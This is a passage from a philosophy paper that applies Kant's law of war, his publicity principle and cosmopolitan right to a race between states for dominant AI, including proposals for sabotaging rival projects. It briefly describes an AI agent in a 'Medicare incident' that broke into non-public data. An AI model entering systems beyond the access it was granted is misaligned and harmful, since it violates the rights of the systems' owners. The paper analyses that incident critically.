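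Shell (2005), in *Kant on Just War and ‘Unjust Enemies’*, largely agrees. She argues that Kant was less averse to force, including pre-emptive war, than people suppose, and more alert to political catastrophe. On her reading, the rightful purpose of war is self-preservation, not punishment, and each state may decide for itself how much force that takes. It must keep future trust possible, but its response need not be proportionate to the wrong it suffered. Her reading supports taking §56 at face value.

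Cavallar (2006), in *Commentary on Susan Meld Shell's ‘Kant on Just War and “Unjust Enemies”’*, replies that Shell makes Kant "a kind of realist" whose views are closer to those of Locke and Vattel than to Kant's own. Their exchange followed the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and Cavallar cites the legal debate about whether that war could count as pre-emptive self-defence. The war also shows the risk of acting on intelligence, since the invaders never found the weapons stockpiles they had given as a reason for it.

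Others look for a middle position. Brasil (2019), in *Paz, guerra e intervenção no pensamento de Kant*, holds that Kant condemned war morally but allowed it, with limited means, in specific cases such as preventive self-defence while the law between states remains provisional. Santiago Oropeza (2023) refuses to call Kant a just-war theorist and explains Kant's concessions to war through permissive law, which temporarily tolerates what a lawful order will forbid.

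Ripstein's *Kant and the Law of War* argues that war is wrong because force decides everything in it, and that this wrong supplies the standards for when and how states may fight. In lectures quoted in McMahan's *The Battle of the Lexicons* (2021), Ripstein concludes that aggressive war is always wrong, whereas national defence involves "only resisting entry into a condition in which force decides". This principle fits the part of §56 about arming better than the part about growth. A state that masses troops on a border has arguably begun to let force decide, so a neighbour that acts against the troops is resisting. But if a state has merely become strong, anyone who attacked it would be the one starting to let force decide.

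McMahan objects that a defender who fights also lets force decide. The victim of an attack could try nonviolent resistance instead, so McMahan thinks Ripstein's principle leads to pacifism if applied consistently. Ripstein can answer that defence protects a nation's right not to have its laws subordinated to another's. McMahan replies that the victim would then have to leave the aggressor's constitution alone, even if that constitution made a second attack almost certain. Kant did not accept that restriction in his discussion of the unjust enemy.

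The simplest way to reconcile the passages comes from *Toward Perpetual Peace*. Just before his examples, Kant wrote that the right of nations presupposes some juridical condition, and that states may create one by a contract for an "enduring and free association" to keep the peace (8:383). He then discussed what "these states" may do, whereas Section 56 concerns states that have no such contract. On this reading, a state may not attack a growing neighbour once both have joined an association for peace, though it might have been entitled to before.

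Nearly every state now belongs to the United Nations, whose Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority. The United Nations is at least close to the association Kant described. If so, 8:384 applies to the present, and §56 describes what states would fall back on if the Charter collapsed. The match is imperfect because the Charter offers no protection against an AI accident and the strongest states sometimes ignore it. But a government that wanted to strike A's data centres could not simply cite §56 and would have to explain why its promise under the Charter no longer held.

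### The publicity principle

Kant bases his objection to attacking a growing neighbour on a general test. He wrote that an action that affects other people's rights is unjust if its maxim is "incompatible with publicity" (8:381). The maxim here includes the aim of the action.

Kant derived the test by setting aside everything empirical in public law, such as the actual relations between particular states. This leaves only the form of a claim of right, which is that it can be made openly. Justice must be something an authority could proclaim publicly, and only justice confers rights, so nobody can have a right that he could not announce. Kant also argued that if someone cannot admit a policy without provoking everyone to oppose it, their opposition is necessary and universal, and only the injustice with which he threatens them all can explain it.

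Keeping a secret does not by itself violate the principle, because Kant asks only whether the policy could still work if it were announced. A tax office can announce that it makes surprise inspections and still keep the dates secret. In Kant's example, a large state may not annex a small one that divides its territory, because if it announced this policy in advance, small states would ally early or other powers would fight over the booty (8:384).

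A policy that could not succeed if it were made public is unjust, but a policy that passes this test may be unjust too, since "whoever has decisive authority need not make a secret of his maxims" (8:385). Kant's example of rebellion implies that a tyrant could pass the test while victims who planned to revolt would fail it. People founding a state cannot announce that they will revolt on certain occasions, because they would be claiming power over the ruler, who would then not be a ruler. The ruler can announce that he will execute the ringleaders of any revolt, because he is strong enough to do it (8:382–83).

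Even the negative half of the test needs care. If a small country announced that it would shelter refugees from a powerful tyrant, he might close the border. The announcement would then defeat the policy without showing that it was unjust. Kant can avoid condemning such a policy if he insists that the opposition must be universal, as his explanation requires. But some of his examples depend on whether a few strong parties would obstruct the plan.

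### Announcing a bid for permanent dominance

If A announced the aim and the danger of its programme in Case 1, B would speed up its own work, try to steal A's models or look for allies, and suppliers might stop selling A the chips it needs. If the programme depended on surprise, the announcement would probably make it fail, and the policy would then be unjust by Kant's principle.

In Case 1, A conceals the danger even from its own public, so it can't fairly answer that it hides only technical details, as every army does. That answer would be fair if A had published the aim and the danger and withheld only the designs.

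A bolder government might publish its aim without being stopped. The United States has openly declared that it means to sustain its global dominance in AI, and no alliance has formed to stop it. Perhaps other governments take this to mean that American companies will sell the best products, which threatens no one's rights. Or perhaps the United States is too strong for the others to resist, in which case we can't judge from its openness whether the policy is just. The closer a state comes to a decisive lead, the more openly it can state its aims without being stopped. So the right time to apply the test is when the state adopts the policy and the others could still resist it.

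If the test depends on whether resistance would succeed, it protects a strong rival like B better than a weak bystander like Kenya. If A announced that it was exposing every Kenyan to a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, Kenyans would object, but they could hardly stop the programme. It would be fairer to ask whether everyone the policy exposes would have good reason to resist it, whatever their strength. This changes how Kant handles some of his examples, but it fits his explanation that opposition reveals injustice because it is universal.

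The licensing statute in Case 2 is already public, and A loses nothing by that. This shows only that A's policy does not depend on secrecy. The legislature could still have accepted too much danger on behalf of people who cannot vote it out.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, offers a way for rivals to restrain each other without a common authority. Each great power would threaten to disable any AI project that came close to giving another power control over the rest. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear attacks in the Cold War. They think the major powers can already sabotage one another's projects, so they present it partly as a description of current conditions. They want governments to make the threat and its limits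 clear in advance.

Deterrence works only if the other side knows about the threat, so it seems to fall under a second principle that Kant proposed at the end of his essay. He wrote that policies that need publicity to achieve their aim agree with both right and politics (8:386). He reasoned that such a policy must suit the public's general aim of happiness and must dispel mistrust, and he left further explanation for another occasion. As stated, the principle is too broad, because it would also approve a protection racket, which fails unless the shopkeepers know what will happen if they do not pay. A threat to disable A's computers would satisfy Kant's reasoning only if it made states trust one another more, and it might make them trust one another less.

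The proposal is still easier to defend than the policy Kant rejected at 8:384. The growing neighbour in his example could avoid an attack only by giving up its power, whereas A can avoid sabotage by stopping one kind of project or letting inspectors confirm that it is safe. If B accepts the same limit, neither state claims a freedom it denies the other.

The threat might make A stop, but A might instead hide the work, hurry to finish it before B could act, or attack the forces B would use. Any of these would bring the danger closer, as in Kant's example. Critics at RAND, an American research organisation, have questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence for similar reasons, and other critics doubt that a government could see a rival's progress well enough to know when to act. A state that threatens nuclear retaliation waits for an unmistakable attack, whereas B would have to act before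 A had done anything to it, based on an estimate of how close A's engineers were to building a machine that has never existed. Acting on such an estimate is hard to distinguish from treating A's likely predominance as grounds for attack.

Whether B may disable a data centre depends on what B would take from A and what danger it would create for everyone else, not on whether we call the act war. McMahan similarly thinks it absurd that a killing could be permissible if we call the conflict a war and murder if we do not. A government therefore cannot lower the justification it needs for disabling a computer by arguing that doing so is not war.

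The danger to everyone else could easily cancel the benefit. To use invented figures, suppose B's sabotage has a 50% chance of working, and that even when it works, A rebuilds half the time and runs the same risk as before. The attempt then lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.75%, which is worth about 2 million expected lives. If the attempt also had a 1-in-400 chance of starting a war that killed a tenth of humanity, the expected deaths from war would equal the expected lives saved. People in Nairobi would be exposed to the war too. B would have chosen that risk for them, and its good intentions would not give it the authority to do so, which A also lacked.

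### The unjust enemy

In §60 of the Doctrine of Right (6:349), Kant gave states wider rights against an unjust enemy. He defined this as a state whose publicly expressed will, in words or deeds, reveals a maxim that would make peace among nations impossible if every state adopted it. His example is a state that breaks public treaties. Such a state threatens the freedom of all nations, so all of them may unite to take away its power to act this way. They may use any amount of force to protect what is theirs, but not the means that Kant forbade in war.

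Kant also protected the enemy's people. The victors may not divide up the country or make the state disappear, because a people cannot lose its original right to unite in a commonwealth. They may make it adopt a new constitution that is less inclined to war. McMahan thinks Ripstein's principle would rule this out, and it goes well beyond what *Toward Perpetual Peace* allows, since that essay bans forcible interference in another state's constitution. Brasil sees it as a way to increase the number of republics that can establish law between nations, with war as the last resort.

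*Toward Perpetual Peace* and the *Doctrine of Right* conflict here as well. In 1795 Kant wrote that neither side in a war can be declared an unjust enemy, because that would presuppose a judge's verdict (8:346–47). In §60 of the *Doctrine of Right* he used the term anyway, while admitting that each state judges its own case. He also called the term redundant, since everyone in a state of nature is in an unjust condition. He reasoned that a just enemy would be one I wronged by resisting, and so would not be my enemy.

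"Reach dominance first" looks like a maxim of the kind Kant had in mind. Only one state can dominate all the others. If every state tried to, each would have to race or strike before another succeeded, and no state could rely on a treaty with one that intended to become too powerful for treaties to bind. "Build the best AI" is different because every state can try to do that at the same time, and those that fail keep their independence.

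Accepting a 1% risk of catastrophe for everyone is harder to fit into §60. If every state did it, a disaster would be very likely, but peace might still be possible, and Kant's criterion for an unjust enemy is that peace would be impossible if every state acted as it does. A reckless state that wanted no power over anyone might therefore wrong people abroad without being an unjust enemy.

One objection is that every great power would qualify as an unjust enemy. Great powers have always wanted to be stronger than their rivals, and Kant thought that every state craves a lasting peace in which it rules the whole world, if possible (8:367). In his book on religion, in a passage Shell quotes, he wrote that each state strives towards a universal monarchy, which would extinguish freedom and with it virtue, taste and science. If this desire were enough to make a state an unjust enemy, any state could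 declare any other to be one and claim a right to use unlimited force against it.

Kant's requirement of a publicly expressed will answers part of this objection, because a desire is not yet a policy and a slogan about winning is weak evidence of one. A stricter standard, which Kant did not state, would require that the state is building the means to control all others and has refused a limit that would bind its rivals equally. Most great powers would not meet this standard most of the time. Those that did would have little reason to call it vague, since they could escape it by accepting the limit.

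Part of the objection still holds. The states that unite against A would still be deciding for themselves whether A met the standard, and B, the strongest of them, would gain most if they decided that it did. Agreement among many states with different interests would be better evidence than B's claim alone, but it would not be a court's judgement. This is a reason to use the label mainly to justify acting together and to be very reluctant to treat it as permission for war.

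Kant expected a universal monarchy to break up through rebellion and faction once it had absorbed its neighbours. A government with loyal AI systems in place of soldiers and officials might have much less to fear from either. If so, other states could not count on outliving an empire, and they would have a stronger reason to unite early than they had in Kant's time. That would be a reason to unite against dominance, though not necessarily by bombing.

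### From protest to force

Kant's arguments suggest an order among the responses open to threatened states, though he did not rank them. A state needs less authority to use a response that takes less from A and creates less danger for third parties.

| Response | What it does to A | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Protest and disclosure of the danger | Takes nothing that belongs to A | Any state may do it |
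| Demand for a treaty and inspections | Asks A to accept a limit | The demanding state offers to be bound in the same way |
| Defensive alliance | Makes it harder for A to dominate others | A threatens them all; no attack is necessary |
| Export controls | Withhold goods that A has no right to | The seller controls its own goods and seeks to reduce the danger |
| Disabling the project | Damages A's property and may start a war | A meets the strict standard for an unjust enemy, disaster is close and nothing milder would work |
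| War | Kills people and may spread | Self-defence against an attack, or authority from a common body |

A demand for a treaty rests on Kant's view that states can and should call on others to join them in something like a civil constitution (8:354). Translators often render the German verb, *fordern*, as "demand" or "require", but Shell prefers "ask" because Kant insisted elsewhere that the federation must be voluntary. On either translation, Kenya may put the request to A and publish the refusal. It may also join an alliance. Kant thought that states could at least ally against a government whose debts would ruin its neighbours (8:346), and a programme that might kill their citizens is surely at least as strong a reason.

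Export controls are the most forceful response that need not be coercive. A has no right to buy anyone else's chips, just as I have no right to my neighbour's flour, and a country that refuses to sell leaves A free to use everything it already owns. Some small countries have this power. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could do more to slow a race by withholding an export licence than most countries could by using their armies.

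Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment that makes them, and it claims authority over some goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. Stopping an American firm from selling governs the American side of a trade, but forbidding a Korean firm to sell to a Chinese one comes closer to making law for both sides. The purpose of the controls also matters. A few weeks before they began, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. A state that uses controls to protect its lead is taking part in the race, not resisting it. Such controls would be much easier to justify if the state offered to lift them once both sides accepted the same verified limits, or if it withheld chips from every laboratory that refused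 such limits, including its own.

Disabling A's project is a different kind of act, because it damages what A holds. If 8:384 is read as governing states that have promised to keep the peace, the mere growth of A's power would not justify it. There might be a case for it if A were about to gain control over all other states and had refused every reciprocal limit. The damage would also have to stay within the project, and many states would need to have openly agreed on the attempt. Even then, their right to act would be uncertain, because each would be relying on an estimate that no court had examined.

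War would rarely meet even those conditions. A 1% chance of catastrophe is not an armed attack, and the people near A's data centres run the same risk as everyone else. In Case 1 their government never told them about it. In Case 2 outsiders can read the statute, press for stricter limits and withhold chips, but they have no ground for force while A is willing to negotiate. In Case 3, if A broke its agreement with B by running a hidden programme, it would fit Kant's own example of an unjust enemy. B would then have the clearest grievance, and other states could join it in cutting off A's supplies until A let the inspectors back in.

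## What cosmopolitan right gives the foreigner who is exposed

The woman in Nairobi can ask her government to pursue treaties, alliances or export controls, but it may be weak, indifferent or hoping for investment from A. Cosmopolitan right is the only branch of Kant's public law that gives a person a claim of her own against a foreign state. Kant granted very little under this heading and did not mention danger that one country creates for people in another. But his reasons support more than the rights he listed, and interpreters disagree about how much more.

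### The right to visit

The third definitive article of *Toward Perpetual Peace* reads, "Cosmopolitan right shall be limited to the conditions of universal hospitality" (8:357). Kant insisted that this hospitality is a right and not a kindness. If a stranger arrives peacefully in another country, its people may not treat him as an enemy, and he may offer to trade or talk with them. He has no right to stay as a guest, which would take a special agreement, and the state may turn him away if it can do so without causing his destruction (*Untergang*) (8:358).

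The German word *Untergang* means downfall or destruction, and some English translations narrow it to death. Kleingeld (1998) suggests in *Kant's Cosmopolitan Law* that the word could also cover mental destruction or incapacitating physical harm. She points to a draft in which Kant mentioned shipwrecked people washed ashore and sailors sheltering from a storm in a foreign harbour (23:173). They may stay at least until they can safely leave.

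Kant limited the right because he was thinking of Europeans who arrived as visitors and then conquered the places they visited. He thought China and Japan had been wise to restrict such guests (8:359). Japan admitted no Europeans except the Dutch. *Kant's Anti-Colonialism Based on the Limited Scope of the Individual Right* (Giesen 2023) describes how Japan confined them to Dejima, an artificial island of 120 by 75 metres with a guarded bridge to the mainland.

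### Why the shape of the earth matters

Kant based the right to visit on what he called the original community of the earth's surface. Originally, nobody has more right than anyone else to be in a particular place (8:358), and each person has a right to be wherever nature or chance has put her (6:262). On an endless plane, people could spread out until they no longer affected each other, but because the earth is a sphere, they eventually have to tolerate one another as neighbours. In §62 of the Doctrine of Right, Kant described the original community as one of possible physical interaction, in which everyone may offer to deal with everyone else (6:352), and not as a time when humanity owned the earth jointly.

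In 1795 distance protected most people from most others, but it protects nobody from a catastrophe that could strike anywhere. The lawless neighbour in Kant's footnote could satisfy me by moving away. But A cannot move far enough away to stop endangering Nairobi, and the woman cannot escape the danger by moving either. The argument from the finite earth therefore fits AI risk better than it fitted the shipping of Kant's day, although he used it only to explain why strangers may approach one another.

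Kleingeld doubts that the earth's shared surface is enough to justify the right to visit. An early commentator, Johann Heinrich Tieftrunk, tried to complete the argument in 1798. He reasoned that everyone must be able in principle to acquire land that now belongs to others, and so must be free to approach the owners. Kleingeld objects that this would protect a prospective buyer but not a shipwrecked sailor. She prefers to start from the innate right to freedom. A state that sent a stranger to his death would destroy his freedom, even though he takes nothing from his hosts by asking to come in.

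Whether cosmopolitan right is based on sharing the land or on innate freedom matters for AI. A right that comes only from sharing the land concerns where people may stand and whom they may approach, but innate freedom can be at stake whenever one party's choice affects another, even from a distance.

### The narrow reading

Wolthuis (2026), in *Is EU Law Positive Cosmopolitan Right à la Kant?*, reads cosmopolitan right very restrictively. He argues that it covers only a foreigner's reception at the border, not his later stay. The foreigner may say what he has come to propose, and the officials may not attack him for it. But Wolthuis doubts that the officials have to listen, since a foreigner has no right to tell a state what to do.

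If the woman flies to A and asks airport officials to stop the programme, they may not harm her, but they may put her on the next flight home. Her position is the same in all three cases, because neither A's licensing statute nor its agreement with B changes how it must receive travellers. Cosmopolitan right gives her nothing if she stays in Nairobi, and nearly everyone at risk will stay at home.

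Wolthuis's premises support more than he concludes from them. He bases the right to visit on a right to be on earth, which he treats as part of innate freedom. This right to be on earth forbids forcing anyone into a place where she cannot live, such as a desert without supplies or an unseaworthy boat. It would be strange if A were forbidden to send the woman to an uninhabitable place but allowed to make Nairobi uninhabitable.

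He also holds that public right exists to bring under law all interactions that people and states cannot avoid. He has in mind travellers who sooner or later reach a foreign border. The woman could not avoid a global catastrophe that A caused, even if she chose never to visit A.

Neither premise makes a 1% risk a violation, because A drives nobody from her home if nothing goes wrong. But the premises do suggest that Kant's list of rights is short because he knew of few ways a state could affect distant strangers, not because his principle applies only within a state's borders.

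### The middle reading

Kant directs his angriest passage at visitors rather than hosts. He wrote that Europeans treated America, the Spice Islands, the Cape and much of Africa as ownerless because the inhabitants "counted as nothing to them" (8:358). In India they brought in foreign troops on the pretext of setting up trading posts, and oppression, war and famine followed.

On the middle reading, the right to visit follows from a more basic status. Every person and every people has rights that foreign states must respect, so no state may act as if foreigners were not there. A resembles the European visitors more than the host at the border, because its programme affects people who never approached it.

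Kleingeld supports this reading with an argument about who holds cosmopolitan rights. Around 1800 the philosopher Wilhelm Traugott Krug objected that Kant had merely renamed part of international law. Kleingeld answers that international law, as Kant understood it, governs relations between states, whereas cosmopolitan law also addresses individuals, as "citizens of the earth" (6:353). Banham (2012), in *Cosmopolitan Right and Universal Citizenship*, also treats the distinction between cosmopolitan and international right as essential to understanding Kant's idea.

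The distinction could matter a lot to the woman in Nairobi. Suppose Kenya's president secretly accepts the risk in return for a share of A's profits. If her only claim against A went through the Kenyan state, this deal would end it. But on Kleingeld's view, she has some standing of her own. What she could still demand is less clear if an elected Kenyan parliament had openly approved the deal, because she would have taken part in the decision through her representatives.

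Kant's cosmopolitan right also protects peoples who have no state. In §62 he discusses herders and hunters such as the Khoikhoi of southern Africa (he called them Hottentots), the Tungus of Siberia and most Native American nations. In *Cosmopolitan Right, Indigenous Peoples, and the Risks of Cultural Interaction*, Waligore (2009) explains that anyone who wanted to settle on their land needed a contract, which required their "explicit, actual, and informed consent". Kant added that the settlers may not exploit the inhabitants' ignorance (6:353).

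This condition about ignorance is probably the part of §62 that applies most directly to AI, because a laboratory and its government know much more about a new model than people abroad do. In Case 1, nobody outside the programme could give informed consent, however much A paid for it. In Case 2, foreigners can read the statute and the auditors' reports, so they could at least negotiate with some idea of the danger.

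The agreement in Case 3 has an uncomfortable precedent in the Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494, in which Spain and Portugal divided newly found lands between them along a line through the Atlantic. The treaty probably prevented some fighting between the two kingdoms, but in it they also decided who would rule people neither had consulted. A and B have a better purpose, since they are limiting a danger rather than dividing territory, but they still decide between themselves how much of that danger everyone else will bear.

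A could count foreigners' lives and so, in one sense, avoid treating them as nothing. The statute in Case 2 might require regulators to give a death in Nairobi the same weight as a death at home. That would be better than ignoring foreigners, and it might make laboratories much safer. But a coloniser could also consider the inhabitants' welfare and still seize their land, and Kant required the coloniser to obtain their agreement.

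#### What was wrong with colonialism

Interpreters explain Kant's objection to colonialism differently, and some explanations help the woman more than others. Giesen thinks Kant objected mainly to colonisers' abuse of the limited hospitality due to individuals. Giesen reports that Ripstein sees the objection as purely legal and bases it on Kant's principles of international law, whereas Inés Valdez thinks Kant worried most about what colonial expansion and rivalry would do to peace in Europe.

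If Valdez is right, Kant's text protects the woman mostly as a side effect, since A's main reason to leave her alone is that reckless programmes make war between A and B more likely. Kant did complain that the Sugar Islands mainly served to train sailors for European wars (8:359). But he also condemned the "injustice" that the visitors showed towards the peoples they visited, which is a complaint on those peoples' behalf, so he probably had both concerns.

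Peter Niesen gives a reason to expand Kant's short list of rights. According to Wolthuis, Niesen thinks that Kant's rules of hospitality describe a cosmopolitan state of nature, in which no institution can settle disputes about what the rules mean, and that the rules would need to change and expand once such institutions existed. Wolthuis disagrees, because Kant placed these rules under public right and held that public right has the same content as the private rights it secures.

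The comparison with colonialism is limited because colonisers took land, whereas A takes nothing from Nairobi if its programme goes well. The inhabitants' right to their land explains why settlers needed a contract, but it does not show that A needs the woman's agreement before exposing her to a risk. To show this, she has to rely on the argument that no party may set the standard of care for everyone else. If that argument succeeds, the middle reading adds that A must deal with her as a person and cannot ignore people who have no state to speak for them.

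### The broad reading

Kant ended his discussion of hospitality by observing that the peoples of the earth had formed a community so close that a violation of right in one place "is felt in all places" (8:360). On the broad reading, this is a reason for common law wherever people can affect one another.

Kleingeld develops the remark into an idea of world citizenship, in which people discuss public matters across borders and support political initiatives that protect everyone's rights. Her later *Kant's Theory of Peace* (2006) gives a more general basis for common law. She argues there that domestic, international and cosmopolitan right all protect external freedom, and that the mere possibility of violating that freedom is enough to require law. If Kleingeld is right, it is enough that A can affect the freedom of the woman in Nairobi and that no law protects her from A. She does not have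 to prove that the programme has already injured her.

Other philosophers also think Kant's cosmopolitan right must cover more than a polite reception. Wolthuis quotes Jakob Huber's remark that the restricted version "would not amount to very much at all". Jeremy Waldron, whose view Waligore discusses, takes from Kant the principle that people must come to terms with everyone they unavoidably live beside, even if they share no values and became neighbours through past injustice.

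On the broad reading, all three cases fall short because most of the people exposed share no law with the states that expose them. They also fall short of the standard in Kant's footnote about the lawless neighbour, for the same reason. Case 3 comes closest, since other countries might later join the common law that A and B have begun.

Kant's remark about what people feel is weak support for this conclusion. He offered it as evidence that cosmopolitan right was not a fanciful idea. It describes what follows a violation of right, so it cannot show that imposing a risk is a violation. Giesen connects the remark with Kant's attack on colonialism and takes it to mean that a serious violation against one people is an attack on all the others. On that reading, Kenya could object on behalf of people elsewhere, but only if A had already violated somebody's right.

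A draft suggests that Kant was thinking at least partly of physical consequences. He compared a violation of rights on another continent to a spark that starts a war, which then spreads back to the place it came from (23:175). An AI catastrophe that started in A and killed people in Nairobi would fit this meaning well, but a secret programme that never went wrong would not, because nobody abroad would feel its effects.

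The broad reading also carries a political danger. Waligore warns that a right to offer dealings could turn into a right to have them. The sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria argued that Spain's war against Native Americans was justified partly because they had wrongly refused the Spaniards entry. If everyone must come to terms with everyone else, a strong state may insist that weaker ones accept a common law that it wrote.

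Waligore argues that peoples whom settlers once dispossessed may reasonably keep their distance until they have better assurances. By the same reasoning, Kenya could refuse to join an AI body that A had designed and still object to A's programme. But while refusing contact protects a people from the dangers of trade or settlement, it would not protect Kenya from a global catastrophe. The case for common law is therefore stronger for AI than for commerce or culture, and Kenya has more reason to insist on helping to write it.

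### Which reading the text supports

The narrow reading best explains the right Kant granted. He limited it in the title of the article, allowed states to turn strangers away, and required a separate agreement for anything more. The text does not grant a general right to migrate or trade.

The middle reading makes better sense of the article as a whole. Kant spent much of it attacking Europeans for what they did after they arrived in foreign lands, and objected that they disregarded the people who already lived there. The middle reading fully explains that objection, which a rule about reception at the border does not, and it gives strangers no more rights of entry than Kant allowed.

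Kant's wider theory supports the broad reading well, but his discussion of hospitality supports it less. The reading depends mainly on his postulate that all people who can influence one another should belong to some civil constitution. Someone who accepts the postulate already has a reason to want common law for AI, and the passage on hospitality adds little to that reason.

### The argument from benefit to the world

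A's government might say its programme will help the very people it endangers. Kant rejected a similar defence at the end of §62 (6:353). Some people justified forcible settlement by saying it would civilise peoples they considered backward and so benefit the world. Others hoped a country could rid itself of criminals by sending them overseas, where they or their descendants might improve. Kant's example was New Holland, now Australia, where Britain had begun to send convicts. He replied that these supposedly good aims "cannot wash away the stain of injustice" from the methods.

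Defenders of colonialism often had bad intentions and exaggerated the benefits, but A could reply that its own promise is sincere and that the gains would reach everyone. Suppose better medicine from the programme can be expected to save 20 million lives, as before, spread evenly over the world. The woman in Nairobi would then have about a 1-in-410 chance of being saved by the programme and a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying in a catastrophe, so the programme would make her safer overall.

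This is a much better defence than most colonisers had, but it does not answer Kant's objection, which does not depend on who gains. Settlers who seized land by force and then built excellent hospitals for the inhabitants would still have seized it. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient without consent when there is no time to wait, but A cannot use that excuse in Case 1, because it chose not to ask anyone.

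The more serious difficulty is that A uses no force against people in Nairobi. Kant started from means that were obviously unjust and denied that a good end could remove the injustice. A can reply that its means are not unjust. Section 62 therefore shows only that if A needs authority to expose foreigners to danger, the promised benefits do not provide it. It does not prove that imposing the risk is wrong.

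If foreigners share the gains, though, A has less excuse for deciding without them. A programme that gives the woman a better chance of living should be easier to defend publicly than one that only endangers her. A could publish the evidence, promise other countries access to the medicines and seek their agreement. If it keeps the programme secret while claiming that everyone would welcome it, others have reason to doubt the claim.

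Kant's remedy of a contract works less well for AI than for land. If one people welcomes settlers and another does not, the settlers can go where they are welcome. But A cannot limit the risk of a global catastrophe to the countries that want its medicines. If Kenya agrees and Tanzania refuses, A would have to either override Tanzania or let it block something Kenyans want, and Kant does not explain in §62 how to choose.

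Kant also considered the objection that scruples about using force might have left the whole earth lawless. He answered that this could not cancel the demands of right, just as revolutionaries may not act unjustly once to establish justice more securely afterwards. A government that wants to win the AI race first and write fair rules for everyone later makes much the same argument as those revolutionaries.

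### An AI agent as a visitor

An AI agent that enters a foreign computer system resembles Kant's traveller more than a training run does, because the agent arrives somewhere. Kant said nothing about machines, so this extends his view. The comparison applies more to smaller incidents, such as the Medicare breach, than to the catastrophe in the three cases.

Kant distinguished a foreigner's access to a country (*Zugang*) from entry into it (*Eingang*). He wrote that China allowed access but refused entry (8:359). An agent that requests a public web page is asking for access, which the site's operators may grant or refuse. When the agent in the Medicare incident broke through to non-public data, it entered without permission. On this comparison, it went from visitor to intruder, and its hosts could shut it out.

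The comparison fails in several ways. The right to visit belongs to human beings, who have to be somewhere on the earth, and an agent does not gain that right because a company has sent it. At most, the company is using it to make an offer. Blocking the agent does not leave anyone stranded in a storm, so Kant's one restriction on turning visitors away would not normally apply. A server is also somebody's property, so its owner can object to the intrusion without appealing to hospitality.

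Still, the comparison answers two excuses. A government might say that a private company caused the trouble, but Kant criticised trading companies too and did not treat their commercial status as a defence. A company might say that its agent came for a harmless purpose. That may be true, and it would make the company less blameworthy than the Europeans who deliberately brought troops to India, but it does not turn a right to approach into a right to enter.

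Kant's praise for China and Japan also suggests that a country may refuse foreign AI systems. Kleingeld argues that a state should judge visitors by what they propose to do, so it may turn away someone who comes to sell opium, but not someone whose skin colour it dislikes. By that standard, Kenya could exclude A's systems from its hospitals or banks if it considered them unsafe. This would protect Kenyans from some accidents, but not from a catastrophe that began in one of A's laboratories.

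### Cosmopolitanism and racial hierarchy

Kant held a theory of racial hierarchy alongside his cosmopolitanism. In an essay of 1788 he described Native Americans as too weak for hard labour and unfit for any culture, and he ranked them below Africans (8:175–76). Giesen notes that even in the Doctrine of Right, Kant wrote of "savages" who had chosen a lawless freedom and formed nations but not states (§53). Given these remarks, a critic can fairly ask whether Kant meant his principles to include the woman in Nairobi.

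One reply is that Kant changed his mind about race. According to Giesen, Kleingeld connects Kant's criticism of colonialism with this change. In *Kant's Theory of Peace*, Kleingeld attributes ignorance and harmful prejudice to him at least through the 1780s. His later writings give non-European peoples the right to refuse settlers and to make binding contracts, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that Europeans should rule them.

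People can oppose violent conquest without regarding its victims as their equals, and in 1798 Kant still wrote that the mixing of races through conquest was bad for humanity (7:320). So there is some evidence that he changed his mind about race, but it is incomplete.

A better reply rests on Kant's stated principle rather than his private beliefs. He held that each person has an innate right to freedom simply by being human, and he stated no exception for race. If he believed in a racial hierarchy, that belief gave him no ground for denying anyone that right, and readers can use his principle to criticise his prejudice. This reply defends the argument without excusing Kant, and people who accept the principle may still apply it unfairly.

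A government today could repeat part of his mistake without any belief about race. A's officials might agree that Kenyans have a right not to die in an AI catastrophe, but assume that only countries with advanced laboratories are competent to decide how much risk is acceptable. Kenyans would then receive protection and perhaps medicine, but have no say in the decision. Section 62 counts against this attitude even if Kant partly shared it, because there he required settlers to obtain the informed agreement of peoples he had described as less capable than Europeans.

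## What institutions would make the risk rightful

For Kenyans to have a say in how much danger A creates for them, Kenya and A need an institution with authority over both. Kant never designed one for dangers of this kind, but his account of the civil condition and his publicity principle together imply four conditions that such an institution would have to meet.

### The four conditions

Everyone the danger could reach must have a representative among those who make the rules. Kant accepted majority decisions, so other states could outvote Kenya, as long as its vote counted on the same terms as theirs. He did not explain what equal terms would be for states of very different sizes. In the United Nations General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, 97 states that together have less than 5% of the world's people could outvote the rest. If votes were proportional to population,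 the seven most populous countries would have a majority. An institution could require both a majority of states and a majority weighted by population.

The rules must be public, and exact enough for an outsider to tell whether A has broken them. If A promises to develop AI responsibly, it remains the judge of whether it has kept its promise, but others can check whether it has stayed under a published limit on the computing power used to train a model.

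A judge who is not a party to a dispute must decide it. Kenya would need to bring its complaint before a dangerous training run begins, not after a catastrophe. If Kleingeld is correct that cosmopolitan right also belongs to individuals, a woman in Nairobi should be able to bring a complaint herself, even when her government would rather not.

Enforcement must bind the strongest state, because a law that restrains only weak countries gives them no assurance against A. The enforcer does not need an army bigger than A's. The European Union has no army, but when Poland did not pay daily fines that the EU's top court imposed in 2021, the European Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. A depends on foreign chips and markets, so a common authority could penalize its disobedience by restricting access to them, though this would be much harder than fining Poland.

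Case 1 meets none of the four conditions. In Case 2, A has a public statute and courts to apply it, but its legislature can repeal the statute and nobody abroad has a vote. In Case 3, A and B have public limits and can hold each other to them, at least while neither wants to leave. But they have no judge with authority over them, and the other 79% of humanity has no representative.

### Kant's congress of states

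Kant thought that, according to reason, states can leave their lawless condition only as individuals do, by submitting to public laws backed by force. They must form a growing state of nations that would finally include every people on earth (8:357). But states do not want this, he wrote, and so they reject in practice what is correct in theory. He therefore proposed, in place of a world republic, a "negative surrogate", a lasting league that prevents war and keeps expanding. He admitted that hostility could still break out at any time.

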